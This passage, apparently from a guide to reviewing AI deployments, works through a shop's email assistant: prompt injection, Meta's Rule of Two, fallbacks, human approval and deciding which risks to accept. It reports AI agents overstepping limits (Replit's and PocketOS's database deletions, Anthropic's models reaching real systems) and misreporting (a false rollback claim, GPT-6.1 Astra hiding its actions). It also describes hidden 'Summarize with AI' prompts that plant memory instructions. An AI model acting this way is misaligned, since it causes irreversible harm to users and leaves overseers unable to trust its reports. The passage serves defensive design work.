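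These models date from 2025, and newer ones resist better. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection. A reviewer still can't infer resistance from general ability. Across the 13 models, attack success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation could easily have been chance. Switching models doesn't get rid of known attacks either. The 44 replayed attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

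### Two rules that assume the attack succeeds

Since no model resists every injection, two widely used rules limit what a successful one can do. Willison warns against what he calls the lethal trifecta, a combination of three abilities in one system:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

If a system can access private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and has a way to send data out, the attacker can get it to fetch the data and send it to them. Loading an image or offering a link for the user to click can be enough to send the data out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

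Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act on its own, and at a minimum needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. The addition of "changing state" is important because it covers agents that can delete files but can't send messages. Such an agent avoids the trifecta because it can't steal data, but it can still do a lot of damage.

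The shop's assistant breaks both rules because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, and sends replies and money. For a similar agent that manages a personal inbox, Meta suggests reading mail only from trusted senders or writing only to trusted recipients. Neither suits the shop, which has to answer strangers. Letting the assistant reply only to the sender would not make it safe, because in this case the sender is the attacker.

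### Five redesigns of the assistant

| Version | What changes | What a hostile email can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts only | A clerk sends every reply and refund | Mislead the clerk | At a minute each, 10,000 drafts take 167 hours of work a day |
| 2. General answers | No order lookup and no refunds | Produce a wrong answer, which goes to the attacker | Staff handle every question about an order |
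| 3. Web form | Customers log in and choose an order and a reason from lists | Nothing, because no free text reaches the model | Unusual complaints go to staff |
| 4. Split system | A model without tools reads the email and picks one of ten labels; ordinary code checks the order, decides the refund and fills in a standard reply | Get the wrong label | Stiffer replies, and rules that somebody must write |
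| 5. Narrow tools | The assistant sees only the status and delivery date of the sender's own order; staff pay refunds | Reveal when the attacker's own parcel will arrive | Staff handle every refund |

In version 1, the clerk limits Meta's property C. Version 2 removes property B, and version 3 removes property A.

Version 4 is harder to classify. The system still has all three properties, but the stranger's words never reach the part that can see orders or make payments. If an injection makes the model choose "arrived broken", the attacker gains no more than a customer could by lying about a broken mug, and the code can limit refunds per customer in either case. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep untrusted input away from decisions about what a system does next. The protection depends on the labels staying fixed. If a developer lets the model add an explanation for a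 second model to read, the stranger's text can reach the second model through that explanation.

Version 5 breaks both rules because it reads strangers' emails, uses private data and sends replies. But an attacker gains almost nothing from an injection as long as code enforces which order the assistant can see. The rules depend on whether a system has an ability, not on how limited that ability is, so they can reject a fairly safe design. Meta therefore presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle of giving each component only the rights it needs.

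Filters still help all five versions somewhat, but the shop shouldn't rely on them. Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, such as blocking a known route for stolen data. A model that has no refund tool can't pay a refund, however persuasive the email is. Based on these numbers, the shop's best choice is probably version 4 for refunds and version 5 for questions about deliveries, with staff handling free-text complaints that fit no label.

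### Harm that the rules allow

Some harmful designs satisfy one or both rules. In Microsoft's example of the extra text in a web address, the summariser sends no data out and takes no action, but the reader gets a slanted summary of an article from a site they trust. Meta says its rule isn't meant to prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, which can harm someone choosing a medicine or an investment.

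Microsoft found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the prompt instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source and recommend it in later conversations. No data leaves the system, and the user may never connect the recommendations with the button.

The two rules treat the missed competition deadline differently. An agent that can't send anything out avoids the trifecta, but if it can mark the email as read, it breaks the Rule of Two, which counts that as changing state. Without the ability to mark emails, the agent satisfies both rules. A hostile email can still make it leave the deadline out of the summary, so the user still misses it.

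Meta's wording is ambiguous about payments. Suppose the shop's assistant could read emails and pay refunds but could see no personal data. It would avoid the trifecta, but whether it satisfies the Rule of Two depends on whether the refund tool counts as a "sensitive system" under B. A team that wants to launch will be tempted to say that it doesn't, so the review should settle this beforehand and count anything that moves money as a sensitive system.

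An assistant's memory can carry untrusted text from one session to another. On Monday the assistant reads a product review and saves a note about it, with no access to orders. On Tuesday a new session reads the note, looks up an order and sends a reply, without reading anything directly from a stranger. If the team treats the note as the shop's own data, each session has only two of the three properties, but the two sessions together have all three, and the reviewer's words can influence both. Meta says the aim is to stop an attack from completing the whole path from A through B to C. To apply that across sessions, the shop has to record where each note came from and treat it as untrusted for as long as it exists.

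Neither rule addresses mistakes the system makes without an attacker. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information this way, and a system that satisfied both rules could do the same.

### Browse with Copilot

Browse with Copilot is a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that clicks, types and moves between pages on a user's behalf. It has all three of Meta's properties, so it is a good example of what a developer does when it can't remove one. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* summarises the review. The team mapped the risks of prompt injection and privacy loss, had a red team try realistic attacks, added layers of safeguards, and launched a preview with user controls and a way to collect feedback.

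The preview began in October 2025 under the name Actions in Edge. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) sets out three layers of defence:

1. Assume that input from any untrusted source may contain hostile instructions. By default the agent could visit only a curated list of sites, unless the user approved others, and software checked the content for attacks.
2. Detect departures from the task. If a second model judged that a site had little to do with the user's request, the agent stopped and asked whether to continue.
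3. Limit the damage if both fail. The agent couldn't use saved passwords, download files, open other programs or change a site's permissions.

Two more defences were still in testing at launch. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can separate it from the user's instructions, and Task Tracker monitors the model's internal activity for signs that outside content has diverted it from its task. Microsoft lists spotlighting among the defences it had implemented across its products by mid-2026.

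The first layer has the same weakness as any list of sites, which is that popular sites contain a lot of text written by strangers. Well-known shops publish customer reviews, and well-known forums consist mostly of users' posts. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* explains that in the recommended "Balanced" setting, the agent works on popular, commonly trusted sites without asking. A "Light" setting lets it act on most sites without permission.

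The third layer also protects less than the ban on passwords suggests. The agent can use the browser's cookies, which keep the user signed in, so an attacker doesn't need a password to reach accounts that are already open on permitted sites. Microsoft has the agent ask for the user's attention before it buys something, books a reservation or sends an email, and the agent may ask the user to take over on banking and email sites. The company also advises people not to use the feature for banking or medical records, and to watch it closely.

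Microsoft suggests that users who want stronger protection delete all cookies first or start with a new browser profile. Meta recommends a similar design for a web research agent, which runs in an isolated browser with no saved sessions and so gives up most of B. Starting without saved sessions would be a safer default, but the agent would be signed out at the start of every task, and many of the errands people want to hand over, such as reordering groceries or changing a booking, begin with signing in.

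## What the system does when something fails

Parts of a system also break without an attacker. The shop's first answer on the form is that emails wait for staff if the model is unavailable. This works only if something detects the failure and the staff can handle the emails.

A failure is easy to detect when a component gives no usable answer. If the order lookup times out, takes a minute to respond, or returns an error code, ordinary software can recognise the problem and switch to a fallback, which is whatever takes over when a component is unavailable or can't be trusted. A wrong answer that looks right doesn't trigger a fallback. If the lookup returns the previous customer's record on time and in the correct format, the assistant will reply to the current customer about someone else's parcel.

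To catch such answers, the shop needs checks that use separate information. For example, code can compare the sender's address with the one on the order record, or refuse a refund larger than the price of the item. These checks can fail too. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a detector of unsafe conditions will make errors of its own if it relies on machine learning. It also recommends that systems hedge when their results are uncertain. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, where it may be able to recognise the object. The shop's assistant could ask for a photograph before it pays a refund.

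### Failing open, failing closed and degraded operation

A system fails open if it carries on without a part that has failed, and fails closed if it stops. In degraded operation, it keeps running with fewer functions or tighter limits.

Suppose the shop adds a fraud check for refunds, and the check crashes. If refunds fail open, the assistant pays everyone who asks, and a fraudster who learns this can crash the check on purpose by flooding it with emails. If refunds fail closed, honest customers wait a few hours for their money, which is clearly better. But the shop may also have a filter that scans outgoing replies. If that filter fails closed, it holds back even a reply telling a customer to unplug a smoking charger, so it should fail open, like the electric lock on a fire exit.

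Degraded operation has its own risks, because the team has probably tested the reduced system less than the normal one. Without the order lookup, the assistant could still answer general questions about returns, and an answer of that kind cost Air Canada money. A backup model from another supplier could keep everything running, but it may be much easier to manipulate, and the shop's 3,000 clean tests provide no evidence about it. The shop should either review the backup as a second system or run it without the refund tool.

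The team has to decide separately for each action what the system does when something fails. During an outage, a shop might stop refunds, let delivery questions wait, and send reports of danger straight to a person.

### Six failures to pose

The answers below describe the shop's first design, before anyone has improved it.

| Failure | Who notices, and how fast | What should stop | What the shop can undo |
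|---|---|---|---|
| **Model unavailable:** the supplier returns errors | Software, within seconds | Replies and refunds | Nothing to undo; emails wait |
| **Half-finished action:** the refund goes out, but the system crashes before recording it | An accountant, perhaps at the end of the month | Further refunds on that order | The missing record, easily |
| **Repeated action:** the payment company confirms late, so the software pays again | The customer, who may keep quiet | The second payment | Only what the customer agrees to return |
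| **Broken monitor:** the program that adds up daily refunds crashes | Nobody, because it looks like a quiet day | Refunds, until the totals resume | Few of the refunds paid in the meantime |
| **Overloaded staff:** the queue grows faster than they can answer | Customers, within hours | Routine work | Not the harm from a late safety warning |
| **False assumption:** a rehearsal uses the live payment account | Whoever reads the bank statement | The rehearsal | Some payments, but no emails |

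Half-finished actions often lead to repeated ones. If a refund was paid but the order record doesn't show it, the assistant will pay again when the customer next writes. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment company ignore a second request with the same number. The code should derive the number from the order and the item. If it creates a new number for each attempt, a model that tries again after an error will send the customer a second payment.

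A monitor should send a message every hour even when the total is zero, so that a missing message raises an alarm. Someone also has to receive that alarm at night, and the shop's form did not specify who.

### Stopping and undoing

Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence, which is how hard the harm is to stop once it begins. Persistence matters for the shop too, because the shop can correct a missing record at any time but can't take back a leaked address.

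In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr reports that it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change live data. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, which the SaaStr team hadn't realised.

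The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, although The Stack quotes documentation that describes rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, but the false answer could easily have led him to give up. The agent's claim that it had "panicked" is no more reliable as evidence of what went wrong than its claim about the rollback. Recovery instructions should come from documentation and from people who have practised recovery, because the system that has just failed may be wrong about what it can restore.

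Replit has since separated the development and production databases. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads live data only through a copy. But when a user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, also apply to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so the last safeguard is the user's review. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint restores only the development database, and users have to restore production separately. A team that has practised only rollbacks would be unprepared to recover lost production data, which matters more.

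An undo option also has to cover the route the agent uses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that people using Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but a command sent by a program took effect immediately. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

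A delay helps only if it lasts longer than people take to notice the problem. In the shop's weekend scenario, if the false complaints begin at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody checks the totals until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours pass. With a 48-hour hold on refunds, the first payments would go out on Sunday evening. Extending the hold to 72 hours, or checking the totals on Sunday afternoon, could save the whole €27,000, though a longer hold would also make every honest customer wait longer.

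The shop also needs a way to stop refunds that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The simplest is a switch at the payment company that cancels the assistant's permission to make payments. The night clerk may use it without asking anyone. Restoring an older version of the software is slower and does less. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, for example, took a day and couldn't withdraw advice that people had already read.

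### How much work a fallback can take

On an ordinary day, the assistant passes 300 of its 10,000 emails (3%) to five staff, who answer 60 each. If the model is down for a day, all 10,000 go to the same five people, and answering them that day would take 167 people. If emails arrive evenly around the clock, a 43-minute outage creates a full day's work for the staff.

The five staff already receive as many emails as they can answer on a normal day, so they can't catch up after an outage. Suppose they answer 300 emails during the outage, and the assistant handles 97% of the other 9,700 when it comes back. That leaves the staff with 291 extra emails, which a sixth person would clear in about five days. A backlog can also build up without an outage. If a new model hands over 4% of emails instead of 3%, the queue grows by 100 a day.

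The shop therefore has to decide in advance which emails staff will read first. A search for words such as "fire" or "hospital" works without a model, though it will miss some urgent emails. The other senders could get an automatic notice that replies will be late, which might stop some of them from writing again.

These numbers are still optimistic, because failures often happen together. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo robotaxi treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes waits for a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations in its early deployment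 and was still adapting them to the size of its fleet.

In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave its California regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to recall cars because its own facilities had lost power. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others.

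SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though that is probably the number of stops rather than cars. Not all the stops were at dark traffic lights. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

The other ways of getting help were failing at the same time. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That may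 be enough when cars need help at different times. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A review that tested one car at one junction would probably have found nothing wrong. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can also notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars needn't send requests about dark traffic lights. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check at junctions where a car would otherwise have requested one.

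### A simulation connected to the internet

A fallback can't help if everyone is wrong about where the system is running. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents during tests of its models' hacking abilities. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment, built by an outside partner, to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

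Anthropic had run the models without the cybersecurity safeguards in its released products, as is usual in such tests, so the isolation mattered even more. It also took a long time to notice the failure. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth, from January, only in August. Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions in real time caught them reliably. Another kind, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

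Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now also faults the models for pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and isolation is easier for a reviewer to check than a model's behaviour.

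The shop could make the same kind of mistake when it replays 30,000 old emails with a dummy refund tool. If someone connects the dummy to the live account, the rehearsal will issue real refunds. Before each rehearsal, a script should try to send one cent and one email to an outside account that the shop controls, and the rehearsal should begin only if both attempts fail. The rehearsal computer also shouldn't hold the live payment password.

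### Human approval as a safeguard

Many teams respond to these risks by having a person approve each risky action. This is less effective because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it (automation bias) and pay less attention after approving many requests (approval fatigue).

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue seems to explain the decline, but it can't explain why so few testers refused at the start. That could be due to automation bias, or to the testers having little to lose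 because they weren't working on their own projects.

Anthropic used this study of its own product to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share to 89.6%. If the clerks did no better than the testers, they would stop about four of the shop's 30 wrongful refunds a day.

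If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code falls back to asking the user for approval. People reviewed these requests poorly in the experiment, though they may read them more carefully when they see fewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

Asking people about larger decisions can reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans. Some of those rejections probably concern style or preference, so the gap doesn't measure how much better people are at spotting danger. Railway similarly collects changes into a list that the user can review before any take effect. A list could help the shop even more, because 300 copies of the same complaint are easier to notice together than one at a time.

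The shop could counter automation bias by having a clerk read the complaint and decide on a refund before seeing the assistant's recommendation. This takes longer, so the shop might require it only for refunds above €100. The amount and the receiving account on the clerk's screen should come directly from the payment request, because the assistant's description of the payment may be wrong. Some actions should have no approve button. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, and the shop could enforce its ban on refunds to other accounts in the same way.

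The shop can also measure how well approval works. Each week it could add ten fake refunds that should be refused to the clerks' queue, with code that blocks payment, and count how many the clerks refuse. If they refused only 20 of the 100 fakes over ten weeks, the shop would know not to rely on approval to stop real wrongful refunds.

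## Deciding to prevent, detect or accept a risk

By now the shop has a list of things that can go wrong and has to decide what to do about each one. It can prevent a problem by making it impossible or rarer, detect it in time to limit the harm, or knowingly accept it. For example, the shop could prevent wrongful refunds by taking away the refund tool, detect them by checking refunds while the payment company still holds the money, or accept them by paying them and budgeting for the loss.

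Teams often prevent part of a risk, detect part of it and accept the rest. For example, a shop can use code to cap each refund at the price of the item, run a check to catch most of the wrongful refunds that remain, and pay for the ones the check misses.

*Manage*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, lists the same four options as CDDO's toolkit: mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept a risk. Mitigation covers both prevention and detection, and avoiding a risk usually means dropping the feature that causes it. The shop's three answers don't include transfer, because insurance changes who pays for a harm but not how likely the harm is. NIST counts both transferred and accepted risks as residual.

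### Acceptance and neglect

At launch, the shop has no safeguard against either an accepted risk or an ignored one. But an accepted risk has a named owner, a reason, a limit and an expiry date, so somebody has to notice if the decision to accept it stops making sense later, for example because volume quadruples or the model changes.

| Field | The shop's entry for clumsy replies | An entry that amounts to neglect |
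|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service, who can switch the assistant back to drafting | "The AI team" |
| Reason | Checking every reply would take 167 hours of work a day, and a clumsy reply usually costs an apology | "Low risk" |
| Limit | 50 complaints about tone a week | "An acceptable level" |
| Expiry | 31 March, or the next model version if that comes first | "Ongoing" |

The owner needs the power to act and preferably a budget that bears the losses if the risk gets worse. A project manager who has promised the launch to the board isn't independent enough and usually doesn't have that budget. The limit has to be a number that the shop measures. Something also has to happen on the expiry date. If the assistant goes back to drafting on 1 April unless the owner renews the decision, somebody will look at the record in March. If the only consequence is a reminder email, people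 will probably come to neglect the risk, even though the paperwork is still on file.

NIST asks organisations to document their procedures for accepting risks and which risks they have accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. Some companies will hesitate, because a signed record that they knew about a danger could help a claimant in court. But having nothing to show a court can hurt a company too, as Air Canada's case suggests.

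### Which findings block the launch

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the planned safeguards are in place. NIST defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks. This works as a definition, but it is better to list the risks than to total them, because harms as different as a wrongful refund and a leaked address can't be added together. NIST also recommends telling downstream organisations about residual risks, known limitations and the requirements for safe operation. The shop is downstream of its model's supplier, so it should ask the supplier for this information before writing its own list.

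The decision to proceed also depends on the system's benefits. NIST asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its intended purpose, weigh its risks against its benefits, and consider alternatives that don't use AI. An assistant with very little residual risk still isn't worth launching if customers have to write again after every reply.

A launch-blocking finding is one that the team must resolve before the system launches. A sensible rule is that a finding blocks the launch if the harm would be irreversible or would fall on outsiders, and nobody can show that a safeguard stops it. An unanswered question should also block the launch if an afternoon's work would answer it.

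| Finding at the shop | Decision | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can reveal a new delivery address | Prevent: remove the address from what the order tool returns | The whole launch |
| Nobody knows whether refunds continue when the order lookup fails | Find out, then prevent | Refunds only |
| The assistant closes a report of a burning charger as an ordinary refund | Detect: send messages about fire or injury to a person | The whole launch |
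| About 10 wrongful refunds a day | Detect | Refunds, until somebody receives the alarms at night |
| Clumsy replies | Accept | Nothing |

The team can resolve a blocking finding by fixing the fault, removing the feature, or producing evidence that the finding was wrong, but not by accepting the risk, because then a blocking finding would require only a sign-off. The reviewers should write the rule for which findings block a launch before they see the results. OpenAI's testers had no such rule to cite when they felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

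Reviews usually end in a launch with conditions, and some conditions are much stronger than others. "Refunds stay off until the lookup test passes" limits what the system can do from the first day. "The team will add monitoring within 30 days" is a promise that the team will have to keep after the pressure to launch has gone. If a promise is unavoidable, it should come with a shutoff that disables refunds on day 31 unless the monitoring works.

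Conditions can also provide evidence. If the assistant handles 500 emails a day for two weeks and clerks check every refund, the shop gets 7,000 real cases. If none of the refunds is wrongful, the 3/n rule from the earlier tests gives an upper bound of about 4 wrongful refunds a day at full volume. But fraudsters may not have noticed the assistant yet, so the bound applies only to customers like those who wrote in during the trial.

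### The refund calculation

For risks that cost only the shop's own money, a sum can settle a lot. Suppose there are 10 wrongful refunds a day, averaging €80. The shop is choosing between three plans:

- Accept them all, and lose €800 a day.
- Pay €200 a day for a check that catches 70% of them before the money leaves. The other three cost €240, so the total is €440.
- Have a clerk approve every refund, which costs €1,000 a day and, for the moment, removes the whole loss.

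Detection wins. If attackers then raise the rate tenfold, the totals become €8,000, €2,600 and €1,000, and prevention wins. With n wrongful refunds a day, the general formulas are

accept = 80n

detect = 200 + 0.3 × 80n = 200 + 24n

prevent = 1,000

Acceptance is cheapest below about 3.6 wrongful refunds a day, detection from there to about 33, and prevention above that.

| Wrongful refunds a day | Accept | Detect | Prevent |
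|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €160 | €248 | €1,000 |
| 10 | €800 | €440 | €1,000 |
| 30 | €2,400 | €920 | €1,000 |
| 80 | €6,400 | €2,120 | €1,000 |
| 100 | €8,000 | €2,600 | €1,000 |

The shop doesn't know n. Detection is cheaper at the earlier best estimate of 30 a day, but prevention is cheaper at the upper bound of nearly 80. Wrongly relying on the check would be the more expensive mistake. It would waste €1,120 a day if n is 80, whereas paying for approval would waste €80 a day if n is 30.

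The shop can also start with detection and switch later. It should switch when wrongful refunds reach 33 a day, but its check catches only 70% of them, so the alarm has to go off at 23 detected refunds a day.

The least certain figure in this comparison is the zero loss under approval, which assumes that clerks refuse every wrongful refund. If they refused only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, €691 of the original €800 daily loss would remain. Approval would then cost €1,691 a day in total, the most of the three plans. Even after the tenfold attack, approval costs less than the check only if clerks catch more than 80% of wrongful refunds. The shop should therefore run the fake-refund test before paying for approval. A hard limit in code, such as no second refund on an order without a manager, may well be cheaper than either approval or the check.

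### Where the sum fails

The calculation treats a loss today as something that the shop can make up tomorrow. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of costing €400,000, which would bankrupt the shop. The expected loss is €400 a day, half the cost of the wrongful refunds, and on that basis the fault deserves less attention. But the chance that it happens within two years is

1 − 0.999^730 ≈ 52%

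and a bankrupt shop doesn't get to average out its losses over the years that follow. Death and injury are irreversible in a more serious sense. A leaked address can't go into the table at any price per leak, because no later saving makes the person at that address safe again. For irreversible harm, reviewers have a good reason to pay for prevention even when the expected cost looks small, and to distrust any plan that relies on learning from the first failure.

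The calculation also assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate, here ten wrongful refunds a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose instead that they all fall on five days, 730 on each, when a successful complaint spreads on a forum. Accepting the losses still costs €292,000 a year. But if staff can look into only 50 alarms a day, the check stops 50 of the 730 and lets 680 through. Detection then costs €345,000 a year instead of €161,000, which makes it more expensive than accepting the losses. A cap on the day's total refunds works much better in a surge because nobody has to recognise a particular refund as wrongful.

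Safeguards can also fail on the same cases. If a check and a clerk each miss 30% of wrongful refunds and their mistakes are independent, 9% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the second safeguard adds nothing. In Anthropic's experiment, the commands that fooled the classifier apparently tended to fool people too. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. At the shop, a fraud check built on the same model as the assistant would probably share even more mistakes with it.

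The most serious fault in the calculation is that it counts only the shop's money. If the assistant wrongly refuses 10 valid claims a day, the shop saves €800, so a team that followed the calculation would leave the error unfixed. Similarly, if the shop pays 2,000 refunds a day and the fraud check wrongly stops 1% of the honest ones, about 20 customers a day wait for money they are owed, but the €440 doesn't account for their wait. Adding a second column for other people's losses would help, though the shop would still decide how much those losses count.

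### Accepting a risk on other people's behalf

Companies accept risks for other people all the time, and the case for letting them do so is stronger than it may sound:

1. Almost every useful service puts somebody at some risk, so a ban on imposing risks would forbid delivery vans as well as support assistants.
2. A company can't ask permission from everyone it might affect.
3. A company may impose a risk without individual consent if the people exposed also benefit, it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable, and it will compensate anyone who is harmed.
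4. The shop's assistant meets those conditions.
5. So the shop may accept the remaining risk on its customers' behalf.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is true, but a company that can't ask everyone can still tell most of them that it uses AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that people often don't know that AI is being used in a way that affects them. The shop could say at the top of each reply that an AI system wrote it, and offer a reply from a person instead. A customer who carries on has then agreed to something, at least if a member of staff answers such requests within a day or so. But the notice goes to whoever wrote the email. If that is an abusive former partner, the person whose address could be disclosed never sees it.

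A defender of the argument can say that if everyone gets faster answers and runs the same tiny risk, everyone might reasonably agree to it in advance. This reasoning works for something like a late parcel. It works badly when some people know beforehand that they are in more danger than others, such as someone who has moved away from a violent partner, because they may not agree to a risk that the average customer would accept. The committee also says that the risks of AI are particularly acute for minoritised groups, such as Black and minority ethnic people, so the same problem applies to them.

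The third premise requires compensation, which depends on the victim finding out what happened and on somebody having to pay. The Joint Committee finds gaps in the law that leave some people without redress. It also objects that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, because those businesses are often less able to spot the risks. The shop may be such a business. It could promise to compensate customers for a fault in the model and then find that its contract makes it pay the full cost.

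Compensation isn't possible for a death. Delivery vans kill people too, and nobody thinks delivery companies should close, but those companies don't decide by themselves how much danger is tolerable. The public sets speed limits and licensing rules through its government, and the companies work within them.

The objection to the fourth premise is that the shop is judging its own case, because it gains from the launch and also decides whether the risk is low enough. NIST suggests consulting independent experts and affected communities. An outside reviewer or a panel of customers would reduce the conflict of interest, though the shop would still choose whether to follow their advice.

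The argument seems sound for losses that are small, reversible and easy to compensate, where people know about the assistant and can avoid it. It fails by its own standard for the leaked address. The shop can easily stop the order tool from returning addresses, so if it left them in, it could not claim to have reduced the risk as far as is reasonable.

### Who defines an acceptable risk

NIST points organisations first to risk criteria from regulators, professional bodies and their own sector. Where none exist, organisations can set their own risk tolerance and plans.

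That absence is common for the most capable models. In November 2026, the UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* reported that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The first of the ten gaps it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, holds that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept.

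That answers the complaint about companies judging the risks they create, but Parliament can't set a tolerable number of wrongful refunds for every online shop, and the report is mostly about much larger dangers. The government could workably define the harms that no company may accept on other people's behalf and leave companies to decide about the rest. Jurisdiction is a harder problem because, as the committee notes, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models. A British threshold might determine whether a model is sold in Britain but have little effect on whether anyone builds it.

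Voters can also accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. A decision by Parliament is more legitimate than one made at a company's launch meeting, and people can contest it openly, but neither decision means that the person harmed has consented.

The committee is right to treat irreversible releases as a separate gap, because most of the conditions a review can attach to a launch depend on being able to turn something off. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, and the committee describes such models as difficult to control once released.

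### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers rarely announce that they rejected a model after a review. OpenAI did so on 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the company's confirmation and the explanation from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems.

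*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes two problems with the model's behaviour. The model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task. It also used outside tools and services and took actions beyond its assignment without asking for permission.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports Jain's account that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. If the shop's payment company rejects a refund, a persistent assistant might ask the customer for a missing detail, which is what the shop wants, or it might issue store credit to get around the rejection, which nobody authorised. Both responses come from not giving up at the first obstacle, so a developer that trains for the first may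 well get more of the second.

Deception makes this worse because it undermines detection. A company might tolerate an agent that occasionally exceeds its instructions if the company can find out quickly and undo the damage. But if the shop's assistant issues the store credit and then records in the case notes that it sent a standard reply, a check of the notes will miss the credit, though a check of the payment company's records would still catch it. OpenAI's customers use its models for far more varied tasks, many with no independent record to check against.

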